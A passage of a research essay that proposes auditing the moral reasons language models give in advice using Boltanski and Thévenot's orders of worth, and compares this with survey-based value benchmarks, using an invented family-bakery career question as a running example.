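# Auditing the moral justifications language models use when they give advice

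## Orders of worth and the question they raise about AI advice

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude usually give reasons with their advice. Auditing those reasons means asking a model for advice on many questions, sorting the reasons it gives into categories, and seeing which categories appear when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular kind of reason. One possible set of categories comes from French sociology, where Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot described a handful of "orders of worth", shared standards of the common good that people use to rank one another and defend their claims. No published audit appears to have applied these categories to model advice, so what follows is partly a proposal that combines a theory about human disputes with methods researchers have tried on other material.

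The running example is an invented question. A 34-year-old works in the family bakery and has been offered a better-paid job in logistics. Should they leave?

Suppose a model recommends taking the job. It might explain that the bakery will never pay as well, that the parents are getting older and will need a child with a steady income, or that a talent for planning is going to waste behind a counter. Each reason supports the same recommendation, but if the parents matched the salary, the argument from pay would no longer hold, while the argument from wasted talent would. A user who accepts a reason also accepts, at least for this decision, a view of what ought to count. This matters more if people follow what they read, and there is some evidence that they do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) observed that models often gave advice confidently but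 inconsistently, and cited studies in which this affected users' later judgments.

### Why a dispute calls for reasons

Boltanski, a sociologist, and Thévenot, an economist, developed their theory in the 1980s, partly in reaction to Pierre Bourdieu, who explained conduct by the dispositions people acquire from their particular life experiences. Cloutier, Gond and Leca (2017), in *Justification, Evaluation and Critique in the Study of Organizations*, describe some of the early fieldwork, in which the two men watched nurses, salespeople and other professionals play games that involved sorting strangers into social categories. Players from very different backgrounds agreed on a classification and explained it by appealing to justice as well as logic. Bourdieu's theory did not easily account for this ability.

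The theory starts from the moment when people who live or work together realise that something has gone wrong and one of them speaks up. Boltanski and Thévenot (1999) argue in *The Sociology of Critical Capacity* that both the critic and the person criticised must then give reasons, and that the same rules of acceptability apply to both. "I don't agree with you because I don't like your face" is not an acceptable reason. In their example, two drivers collide, one with a sick wife and a boss who humiliated him, the other having just lost his mother. To avoid a fight, they have to set these private troubles aside and talk about things that would matter in any similar collision, such as the highway code and the state of the tyres. On this account, a justification is legitimate when the speaker could stand by it in front of any newcomer.

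Jacquemain (2001), in *Les cités et les mondes*, illustrates the same step with a postman who will not hand a registered letter to the addressee's spouse. If the spouse says "I want it," that is only a show of force, but "As the legal spouse I am entitled to it" presents the case as an instance of a general rule, and the postman has to answer with a rule of his own. In the bakery, "I feel like going" differs in the same way from "people should be free to work where their skills count."

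Disputes are hard because several general standards are available and they conflict. Boltanski and Thévenot ask who should get the first plate at a dinner, the host's grandmother or the host's boss. Either choice ranks the guests, and each ranking is reasonable by its own standard. Boltanski and Thévenot think there are only a few such standards, which sets them apart from both philosophers who look for one universal procedure and sociologists who find as many value systems as social groups. They tie the standards to situations. An engineer who defends a prototype by its test results in the morning and attends a union meeting in the evening has to be able to set aside the principle of the first setting when entering the second. Jacquemain contrasts these standards with "values" in the ordinary sense, which people are supposed to hold in every situation.

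An audit therefore can't conclude that a model favors appeals to family duty in general if it makes one when answering the bakery question, since that question is about a family firm. Only a range of questions could show which justifications the model uses by default.

### The six orders

In *On Justification* (2006, translated from a French book of 1991), Boltanski and Thévenot distinguish six orders and match each with a political philosopher. They took arguments from daily life from fieldwork on disputes, and the principles behind them from classics of political philosophy, which state those principles more fully than people do in a quarrel. They took the objects and typical characters from handbooks for people working in companies: a guide to creativity for executives, a manual of good manners for the newly promoted, a public relations textbook, two trade union guides and a book on productivity.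 They found no suitable French guide for the market, so they used a translation of *What They Don't Teach You at Harvard Business School*.

The table follows their descriptions, except for the last column, which is invented. "Fame" is the order that they also call renown or opinion.

| Order | Principle | Measure of worth | Worthy person | Philosopher | Bakery advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired | Grace or creativity, whatever others think | Passion, originality | The artist | Augustine | "Take the job: baking was your parents' calling, and you have felt drawn elsewhere for years." |
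| Domestic | Trust, tradition and personal ties | Esteem, known by word of mouth and example | The father, the head of the house | Bossuet | "Take the job: a steady salary will let you look after your parents as they looked after you." |
| Fame | The opinion of others | The number of people who grant recognition | The celebrity, the opinion leader | Hobbes | "Take the job: everyone knows the company, and people will notice you there." |
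| Civic | The general interest, above private interests | Collective interest, in official form | The elected delegate | Rousseau | "Take the job: the staff elect their representatives, and you would have the same rights as everyone else." |
| Market | Competition for scarce goods | Price | The rich buyer or seller | Adam Smith | "Take the job: the offer is what your work is worth, and the bakery cannot match it." |
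| Industrial | Efficiency | Productivity, in figures | The expert | Saint-Simon | "Take the job: your gift for planning will achieve far more in a large operation than in one shop." |

All six sentences recommend leaving, but six that recommend staying would be just as easy to write. The market order could favour the bakery because the child will one day own a business that would sell for a good price, and the industrial order because nobody else can run the ovens so well. An auditor who knows only what a model recommends therefore knows very little about the kind of reason behind it. Vocabulary can also mislead. The domestic sentence in the table mentions a salary, but the money matters only as a way of repaying one's parents.

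Boltanski and Thévenot insist on separating market worth from industrial worth, the distinction English-speaking readers least often expect, since both sound "economic". Market worth depends on what other people will pay now, while industrial worth depends on reliable performance and plans for the future. An expert may therefore have high industrial worth while earning little.

The handbooks illustrate the six orders of worth but cannot show that there are exactly six, because Boltanski and Thévenot picked each handbook for the particular way of defining worth it displayed. They concede that the number is not a magical one, and that orders are historical constructions, some of which lose their hold while others emerge. Jacquemain, who also notes that they limited their claims to the French case, recommends treating the six as a working hypothesis. That seems right, and it means that coders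 in an audit need a category for reasons that fit none of the six.

Two later candidates for an order of worth have drawn the most attention, and one of them is ecological. In *An Ecological Justification?* (2017, translated from a 1993 article), Lafaye and Thévenot studied conflicts over how to develop natural sites and considered three possibilities: ecological arguments might fit into the existing orders, form a new order built on the same model, or force a change to the model itself. The third possibility is serious because the model ranks human beings by what they do for a human common good, and some ecological arguments are made on behalf of rivers or animals. In the bakery case, an ecological reason might be that planning fuller lorries would save more fuel than any change to one shop's ovens.

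The other addition is the project-based order. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, Boltanski and Chiapello drew it from management writing of the 1990s and called it the "projective city". People rank high in this order if they make connections, stay adaptable and move from one project to the next, and low if they cling to a single post. An example is "Take the job, because you will meet people who can bring you into the next thing." Such reasons may well be very common in career advice. If so, an audit restricted to the original six orders would misclassify them as market or industrial and inflate the count there.

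### What an order has to satisfy

Boltanski and Thévenot accept a ranking as an order of worth only if it respects common humanity, meaning that all persons are equal as members of humanity before anyone ranks them. They also require an order, a principle by which people in a given situation count as more or less worthy. These two requirements are in tension, and Boltanski and Thévenot reconcile them by separating persons from the states they are in. Worth attaches to the state, which can change, so a ranking that fixed people in their places permanently would not qualify. Eugenics fails for this reason, and they cite Alexis Carrel's attempt at a eugenic order as an example.

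An order must also serve a common good, so that the high standing of some people benefits the rest. In Bossuet's version of the domestic order, the king resembles a father who sacrifices himself for his subjects. In Smith's market, individual desires for scarce goods add up to a harmony that nobody intended. This condition separates a market justification from greed, but it also makes some of the most common phrases in advice hard to classify. "You would have more money" could be an appeal to a standard that others could accept, or only a description of what the user would enjoy. A theory of public disputes may also not apply to private advice at all. In *Enlarging Conceptions of Testing Moments and Critical Theory*, Thévenot himself describes more personal ways of dealing with the world that need no public justification.

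The theory assumes that no conception of the common good is superior in advance, so none of the orders outranks the others. Cloutier and colleagues call this the assumption of symmetry, and under it the sociologist's opinion on the matter is worth no more than anyone else's. An auditor therefore can't derive an ideal mix of reasons from the categories. In practice, some orders do prevail. In four public hearings on shale gas fracking in Britain, market justifications took precedence over the rest, according to a study by Daniel Nyberg and Christopher Wright that Cloutier and colleagues report.

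### Tests, denunciations and compromises

People settle a dispute within one order by a test, a procedure that shows how worthy someone or something is by that order's standard. Tests depend on objects. When a colleague complains that the best computer has gone to a programmer who is not the best, both sides can inspect the relevant programs, credentials and machines. In the bakery case, the offer letter is a market test, and a year of production figures would be an industrial one. The evidence for the domestic order would be the word of people who have known the family for decades.

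Denunciation is criticism of one order from the standpoint of another. In its milder form, the critic accepts the test but complains that something foreign to it has affected the result. Boltanski and Thévenot give the example of a school examination in which the pupil's accent and elegant jacket influence the teacher. The remedy is a fairer examination. In the harsher form, the critic rejects the test itself, as when a teacher says that while the police are beating students in the street outside, solidarity with those students matters and the examination hardly does. In the bakery case, a critic who says "they only made you the offer because the manager knows your uncle" accepts the hiring test but wants it to be fairer. Someone who asks "How can you talk about pay when your father is ill?" wants a different test altogether.

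Advice often contains gently worded denunciations of this second kind. When a model advises a user not to "let guilt about family expectations hold you back", it mentions the domestic order only to play it down. A count of every passage that mentions family would wrongly include this sentence as an appeal to the domestic order.

A compromise joins two or more orders without settling which ranks higher. For example, "workers' rights" combines the civic order, where citizens have rights, with the industrial order, where workers matter. Compromises are easy to attack because no principle justifies the combination, but they last longer when people build them into an object or an institution. Cloutier and colleagues describe a study of small camembert makers who faced pressure to mass-produce or go out of business. The compromise was a protected label of origin for cheese made by traditional methods,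 which turned a regional custom into an official standard.

A compromise in this sense is a feature of the reasoning, so a recommendation that gives each side part of what it wants is not necessarily one. "Take the job but help out on Saturdays" divides the user's week, but the argument for it may be entirely financial. "Take the job for three years and come back with the skills to keep the family shop alive" is a compromise because it makes industrial competence and family continuity support each other without deciding which matters more.

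### How a model comes to have defaults

A default is what a model does when the prompt does not ask for a particular kind of reason. Models acquire their defaults in stages. In the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this objective encourages a model to learn how often the people who wrote the text say different things. If most of the career advice in the collection is about pay and skills, the model's advice will initially tend to be about them too.

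Developers then tune the model on human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues object that this method fits the model to an average rater and treats disagreement as noise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that commercial developers could in principle aggregate feedback in ways that preserve disagreement, but that pressure for consistency and ease of use favours one coherent way of answering.

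Tuning can turn a modest majority among raters into near uniformity in the model's answers. In the textbook version of the method, tuning multiplies the model's original odds between two answers by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that cites pay, 40% prefer one that cites family, and the untuned model gives each equally often. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the tuned model's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it cites pay in roughly 98% of its answers. These numbers are invented, and real training departs from the textbook in many ways, but nothing in the objective rewards a model for giving the minority's reason 40% of the time.

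Experiments offer some support for this. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods of tuning models to follow instructions narrow the range of answers they give to questions with many valid answers, and make them worse at matching the spread of human responses. Models without this tuning did better on both measures but were less usable because they followed instructions poorly. Sorensen also developed a tuning method that recovers some of the lost variety, so a model can be usable without its answers narrowing as much. These experiments make it plausible that a tuned model draws on a narrow range of reasons, but they did not sort reasons by order of worth, so they don't show which reasons remain.

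Written guidelines also influence the advice a model gives. Companies describe how they want their models to behave, and they use these documents in training or put instructions at the start of every conversation. A rule that a model should respect the user's own choices could make it slow to tell a 34-year-old what a child owes to parents, even if nobody at the company has a view about cases like the family bakery. An auditor sees the combined result of all these influences and cannot tell from the answers alone which of them produced a given default.

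### Three kinds of pluralism

Calling a model with a narrow repertoire "not pluralistic" is ambiguous because the word has several meanings in this field, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three of them.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Here the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is pluralistic in the Overton sense if its output covers the whole set. Asked about the bakery, it would present the case for leaving, the case for staying and any serious options in between. Sorensen and colleagues name advice as a domain where this would help, because it encourages deliberation over snap judgement. They also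 warn that a poorly defined window produces false balance.

*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a given point of view. The model receives a question and an attribute, which might be a philosophy, a culture or a single value, and its response has to be consistent with that attribute. For example, a user could ask for advice from the point of view of someone who puts family first.

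A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where M is the model, H the humans, y the answer and g the group. If 30% of a population would advise staying in the bakery, the model should advise staying about 30% of the time.

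These definitions apply to a model's answers, so they need to be adapted before an audit can use them to assess its reasons. A model might present both leaving and staying fairly but argue for each entirely in terms of lifetime earnings. By the usual definition it would have covered the window, even though it used only one order of worth. Another model might always recommend leaving but give reasons from five orders.

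An audit of defaults therefore doesn't measure steerability, which requires a separate experiment. The audit's prompts deliberately name no point of view, and a model that never mentions family duty unprompted may argue from it very well when asked.

Coverage can be measured only in part. Coders can record how many orders appear in a single answer and across repeated answers to the same question. They cannot tell from the answers which reasons ought to have appeared, because that depends on what people find reasonable in such a case. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that variety alone is poor evidence, since a model can produce many views that nobody in the relevant population holds. Their survey also suggests that there is little existing work to draw on. Of the 38 entries in their classification of 29 papers, only four concern Overton pluralism, against 16 for steerable and 18 for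 distributional, although their entry rules were strict and they do not offer the counts as a census of the field.

The distributional question suits an audit best because an audit's main result, the profile of a model's reasons, is a set of shares. Answering it requires a comparison set of human advice on the same questions, and matching the overall shares would not be enough. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the groups gets the overall figure of 50% right but both groups' figures wrong. Similarly, a model could cite family loyalty as often as human advisers do overall, but cite it to people choosing between two corporate jobs and omit it when the question is about a family bakery.

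## Survey-based value benchmarks compared with coding a model's reasons

Researchers who study the values of language models have mostly used survey-based benchmarks, partly because questionnaire answers already exist for thousands of people in dozens of countries. Building a set of human advice to compare a model with takes much more work. In a survey-based benchmark, researchers give a model questionnaire items, score its answers and often compare the scores with those of humans. There would be little need to code a model's reasons if these results showed how it argues when it gives advice.

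### From questionnaire item to score

Interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people about their beliefs since 1981 and record most answers as numbers, often from 1 to 10. The survey covers 55 countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares models with participants in six of them. The number of participants per country ranged from 1,200 in Czechia to 3,036 in China.

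Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It combines 353 questions from the World Values Survey with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. One question is about whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, with options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option and the share of respondents in each country who had chosen it. They then measured the similarity between the two sets of numbers and averaged it over all questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) refines this method by weighting respondents by demographic group, so that the human figures better represent the public.

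The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of that country's respondents, sometimes much too far. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model by default gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. The probability rose to 73.9% when the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, although only about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that option.

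Other questionnaires come with a scoring key, so a model can be scored without comparing its answers to people's. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly someone endorses five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave models a version in which they rate how relevant 15 considerations are to deciding what is right and how much they agree with 15 statements, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." The score for each foundation is the average rating of its items.

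In Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The ratings yield scores for ten values, including tradition, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers subtract each respondent's overall average from their scores. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants gave hedonism an average of 4.31, well above the middle of the scale, but they rated most of the other values higher, and its corrected score was −0.12.

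Among Schwartz's values, tradition resembles the domestic order of worth, and achievement somewhat resembles the industrial order. The resemblance is limited because Schwartz's values describe a person, whereas the order of worth someone argues from depends on the situation. Someone who scores low on tradition may still argue from family duty when the question is about a family bakery.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

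GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare a model's answers with a country's. Let P and Q be two distributions over the same options, and let M be their average, ½(P + Q). The distance is

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ), where D(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ).

*CultureBank* (2024) gives the same formula for this benchmark. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as P moves away from M. This divergence depends on the order of the two distributions and has no upper limit. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance instead because it is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting this distance from 1 gives the similarity.

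Suppose a survey includes the item "A grown child should put the family business before a better-paid job." A model gives "agree" a probability of 10% and "disagree" 90%. In country A, 30% of people agree, and in country B, 70% do.

For country A, the average M is 20% agree and 80% disagree.

- D(model‖M) = 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.053
- D(A‖M) = 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.041
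- The distance is the square root of their mean, about 0.22, so the similarity is 0.78.

For country B, the same steps give divergences of 0.326 and 0.265, a distance of 0.54 and a similarity of 0.46. The model is closer to country A, as expected.

A coin toss that agrees half the time would have a similarity of 0.83 to both countries, so it would beat the model even in country A, where the model shares the majority's view. The score rewards a similar spread of answers, which a model can have without holding any view. A confident model loses points even when it sides with the majority. This penalty matters in practice because Durmus and colleagues found that their model sometimes put nearly all its probability on one option. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose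 it.

The formula also ignores the order of the options. Moving a fifth of the respondents from "agree strongly" to "agree" can change the distance as much as moving them to "disagree strongly".

Other measures have their own problems, and how researchers obtain the answers can matter more than the measure. Libovický scaled World Values Survey answers from 0 to 1 and took the squared difference between average answers. Between human populations, this ranged from 0.009 for the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A small Mistral model that reasoned before answering scored 0.022 against American data when Libovický sampled its answers at random, which is about as close to Americans as other Western populations are. With the same prompts, but always taking the most probable next word, the model scored 0.188, which is much further from Americans than Germans are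 from Iranians.

The Mistral model had the better of those two scores, but its answers were correlated with one another in a different way from people's. People who want a larger role for religion, for example, may also be more likely to think mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far the pattern of correlations between a model's answers differed from the human pattern. The Mistral model's distance was 1.62, while no two human populations were more than 0.95 apart. All four models in this study were small, and larger ones may do better, but agreement on individual questions clearly isn't enough to show that a model's values are related to one another as a population's are.

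### Forced choices and free answers

People who ask for advice don't normally provide a list of options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this difference affects the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz with 62 propositions and no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that had used the test on models, 10 of which had instructed the model to pick an option. Without that instruction, several of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant did so only about three-quarters of the time. They also tried prompts meant to get more valid answers, including one warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die.

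They then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write freely about each proposition, for instance as a blog post, but still to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it had to pick an option and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

Such a one-sided result looks like a habit of agreeing, and later research makes that more plausible. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. A good personality test includes items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Half the difference between the two ratings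 measures the trait, and half their sum, minus the middle of the scale, measures the bias toward agreeing. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both has a trait score of (4 − 4)/2 = 0 and a bias of (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1, so its answers reflect how it uses the scale rather than how anxious it is.

On the personality test, this bias explained 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. It was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear. Meyer and colleagues did not test value questionnaires, so I would not apply their percentages to those. Subtracting the respondent's average, as Schwartz's method does, removes a constant lean towards high ratings, which remains in the plain averages of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

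*Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs rating scales with open text because of this tendency to agree. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the Political Compass. It concedes that the test misses much of what a model might argue, but defends it as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison. Researchers also disagree about which settings matter. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that on another political quiz, the prompt significantly affected every model's results and the settings for sampling words did not, whereas Libovický found that sampling had large effects.

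*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of formats so far, using 5,144 situations from four existing collections. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own answer. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in every pairwise comparison, and wrote its own answer about legal options and safety.

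Chetvergov and colleagues inferred a ranking of Schwartz's ten values from each format. Across the 17 model set-ups with complete data, the median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The true correlation for free answers could be higher, because the automatic scorers used to identify values in the text often gave conflicting results, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, an auditor can't safely infer from ratings what a model writes when it advises someone.

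### Whether questionnaire scores predict advice

In an October 2025 study, Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with the moral advice the same models gave. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and tests of sexism and racism, then asked them for advice on 227 dilemmas, each tied to one foundation. The dilemmas came from an existing collection and from Reddit advice forums. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately kept some colleagues from hearing about an event, and Julia wonders whether to tell them.

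For each dilemma, the researchers specified an action and whether it favoured the foundation. For instance, keeping quiet about the event favoured authority. GPT-4o judged whether the advice matched the action, and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample of 100 answers. A model's advice score for a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice favoured that foundation. Jung and colleagues then ranked the models by questionnaire score and by advice score, leaving out one model that didn't follow the instructions. For each of the five foundations, the correlation between the two rankings was negative or weakly positive.

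Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as theory and human studies predict, so the questionnaire results were not just noise. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, between 40% and 72% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model.

This is good evidence against predicting a model's advice from its questionnaire score, though I think it is weaker than it looks. The models gave rather similar advice. Their scores all fell between 0.23 and 0.34 for authority and between 0.59 and 0.71 for fairness, with some variation from run to run. A ranking of 16 models within such narrow ranges partly reflects noise, so even an excellent questionnaire might have shown a weak correlation.

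The link between actions and foundations is also debatable. In one dilemma, John's gentle dog has bitten a child, and advice to keep the dog counts against care. Many people would keep the dog because they care about it. The score doesn't reflect why a model recommended something, either. A model that advises Julia to keep quiet because she might lose her job gets the same credit for authority as one that says she owes her boss respect.

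*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows how much the values a recommendation serves can differ from the values used to justify it. AI advisers were built around participants' questionnaire results, and for most participants, one adviser recommended the option that served achievement or power but justified it by concern for others.

People's choices don't match their questionnaire answers very closely either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different Schwartz value. They compared the values that respondents chose with the same respondents' scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The correlation across the ten values averaged 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks. When the researchers repeated some scenarios with the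 options in a new order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Any criticism of the questionnaires based on models' inconsistency should therefore take people's inconsistency into account.

The ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair, while people varied widely. This fits the idea that training narrows a model's repertoire. However, GPT-4o and Qwen wrote all the options, and they may have made the actions for some values sound more sensible than others. The models also chose between ready-made actions, so the results don't show whether they would have given similar reasons. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises other studies that have also found substantial gaps between the values models state and the values their decisions suggest.

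### Whether choices fit a stable ranking

Many value benchmarks end with a list of what a model considers most and least important. Such a list only makes sense if the model's choices are transitive, meaning that if it treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disrespect, it also treats cruelty as worse than disrespect. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether five models met this condition: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

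Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of people violating seven moral principles. A model might have to decide whether it is worse for a woman to swerve her car to hit a squirrel or for a coach's wife to sponsor a bake sale for the rival team. Seven principles make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model faced 12 sets of pairs, for a total of 60 sets across all models. For each pair, they recorded the probability of each answer and then applied three tests.

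- The weak test requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. 36 of the 60 sets passed.
- The strict test requires it to follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. Only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- The mixture test allows the model to draw a different ranking each time, as if several people with consistent views were taking turns. 13 sets passed.

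Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak and unstable this structure is, but it is still far from random. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to settle 21 pairs, or 0.24%, form a ranking, so a model choosing at random would almost never pass even the weak test.

The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad.

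Averaging concealed nearly all of this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose in one set a model picks cruelty over disloyalty 90% of the time, disloyalty over disrespect 90%, and disrespect over cruelty 70%. In another set every preference is reversed: the model picks disloyalty over cruelty 60% of the time, disrespect over disloyalty 60%, and cruelty over disrespect 90%. Both sets of preferences are circular. But the averages are 65% for cruelty over disloyalty, 65% for disloyalty over disrespect and 60% for cruelty over disrespect, which gives a consistent ranking of cruelty, disloyalty, then disrespect that the model followed in neither set.

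An audit of reasons faces the same danger, so it should examine results question by question before averaging them. But it doesn't require a model to have one fixed ranking, since changing standards between situations is normal in Boltanski and Thévenot's theory. The theory wouldn't justify a model changing its reasons because two options swapped places, though. Wasson and colleagues also tested the models with reasoning switched off and used only the first word of each answer, so we don't know whether deliberation would make the choices more orderly.

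### Scoring free text against survey statements

Researchers can keep the surveys' human data and still let the model write freely. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) picked five topics from the World Values Survey: God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. They told an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to answer as a person of a certain age, nationality and sex in an "ethnographic interview". They asked questions on the five topics and a general question about the persona's most fundamental beliefs and aspirations. Repeating each prompt 50 times gave them 56,400 answers.

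A second model compared each answer with statements based on the survey, such as "God is very important in my life", and marked it 1 if it resonated with the statement, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it conflicted. Benkler and colleagues weighted these marks and added them up to place each answer on a scale from traditional to secular, where they could also place human respondents. They had to include opposite versions of each statement because a moderate answer, such as "God is moderately important to me", conflicted both with God being very important and with God being irrelevant.

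In the analysis that used answers to the general question, the model's scores explained about 80% of the variation between demographic groups in the United States, but 8% in Japan and 1% in Nigeria. The average error for Nigeria was still among the lowest because the scores were close to the country's overall level of traditionalism, even though they barely reflected which groups were more traditional than others.

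For advice, the three-way marking has an advantage over counting topics because it can record a denunciation of a value as a conflict. For example, advice not to let guilt about family hold you back would score −1 against an invented statement such as "Adult children have duties to their parents". However, the method can only detect what the chosen statements cover. If a model said that the 34-year-old's talent for planning was going to waste in the bakery, that reason would probably be marked neutral on all five topics. An answer can also agree with a statement without using it to justify the recommendation. Benkler and colleagues always assigned the model a persona, so their results concern its ability to speak for others rather than how it answers by default.

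### Choosing between the two methods

Surveys currently have strengths that coding by order of worth lacks. They have large national samples, and psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to questionnaires such as Schwartz's. Respondents also recognise themselves in the results. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from Schwartz's questionnaire and one that a model had inferred from their chats, and 75% preferred the one from the questionnaire. Nobody has comparable evidence that coding by order of worth captures something stable about a person.

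Model data are fairly cheap to collect. Jung and colleagues spent about $59 running two Gemini models through all their tests and tasks, and about $8 using GPT-4o to prepare dilemmas and judge the advice. Human data are more expensive. Huang and colleagues paid about $1,300 for 55 participants. A survey-based benchmark can avoid this expense by reusing existing answers, but an audit of reasons has to collect human advice and then code it.

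A survey is the better way to test whether a model's opinions resemble those of a country's people. To learn what reasons a model gives users who ask for advice, researchers have to study the advice itself, though a survey can at most suggest where to look.

| | Survey-based benchmark | Coded reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor observes | The option a model picks, or the probability of each option | The reasons in advice that the model writes freely |
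| Human data available | National samples, often of more than 1,000 people, and known measurement properties in humans | No ready-made set by order of worth; the auditor must collect and code human advice |
| Cost | Low: existing items, automatic scoring and existing human answers | Low for the model's answers, higher for human advice and coders |
| Comparability across countries | Strong for human answers to the World Values Survey; less certain for models | Unknown, since the six orders come from French material |
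| Exposure to wording | High: the prompt, the order of options and the pressure to choose can all change the score | Wording still matters, but there are no options to reorder |
| Coder error | Very little when the model picks an option | Affects every count, so the auditor has to measure it |
| What a high score means | The model's answers are spread like a population's, or it rates a value highly | A large share of the model's stated reasons appeal to that order |

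## Turning the theory into codes for advice

Coders who sort a model's reasons by order of worth need written rules, because two people who have read the same theory can still disagree about whether a sentence on salaries appeals to the market. An auditor can borrow many of these rules from the method for coding public debates by order of worth that Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio (2016) describe in *Justifications analysis*. They developed it after noticing that the same kinds of justification recurred in two separate projects, one on globalization in the Finnish press and one on local disputes in Helsinki and Lyon. Some of the rules have to change because advice to a single person differs from a public debate, and there are serious doubts about whether the theory applies to private advice at all.

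### How Justifications Analysis codes a newspaper

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio introduce the method with an imaginary day-care centre that a city plans to close. Parents could justify the same demand, to keep it open, in several ways. They could argue that every child has a right to proper care (civic), that small units cost less than large ones (market), or that experts planned the centre around research on children's language (industrial). They could also call it the heart of the neighbourhood (domestic), or point out that longer drives to another centre would cause more pollution (ecological).

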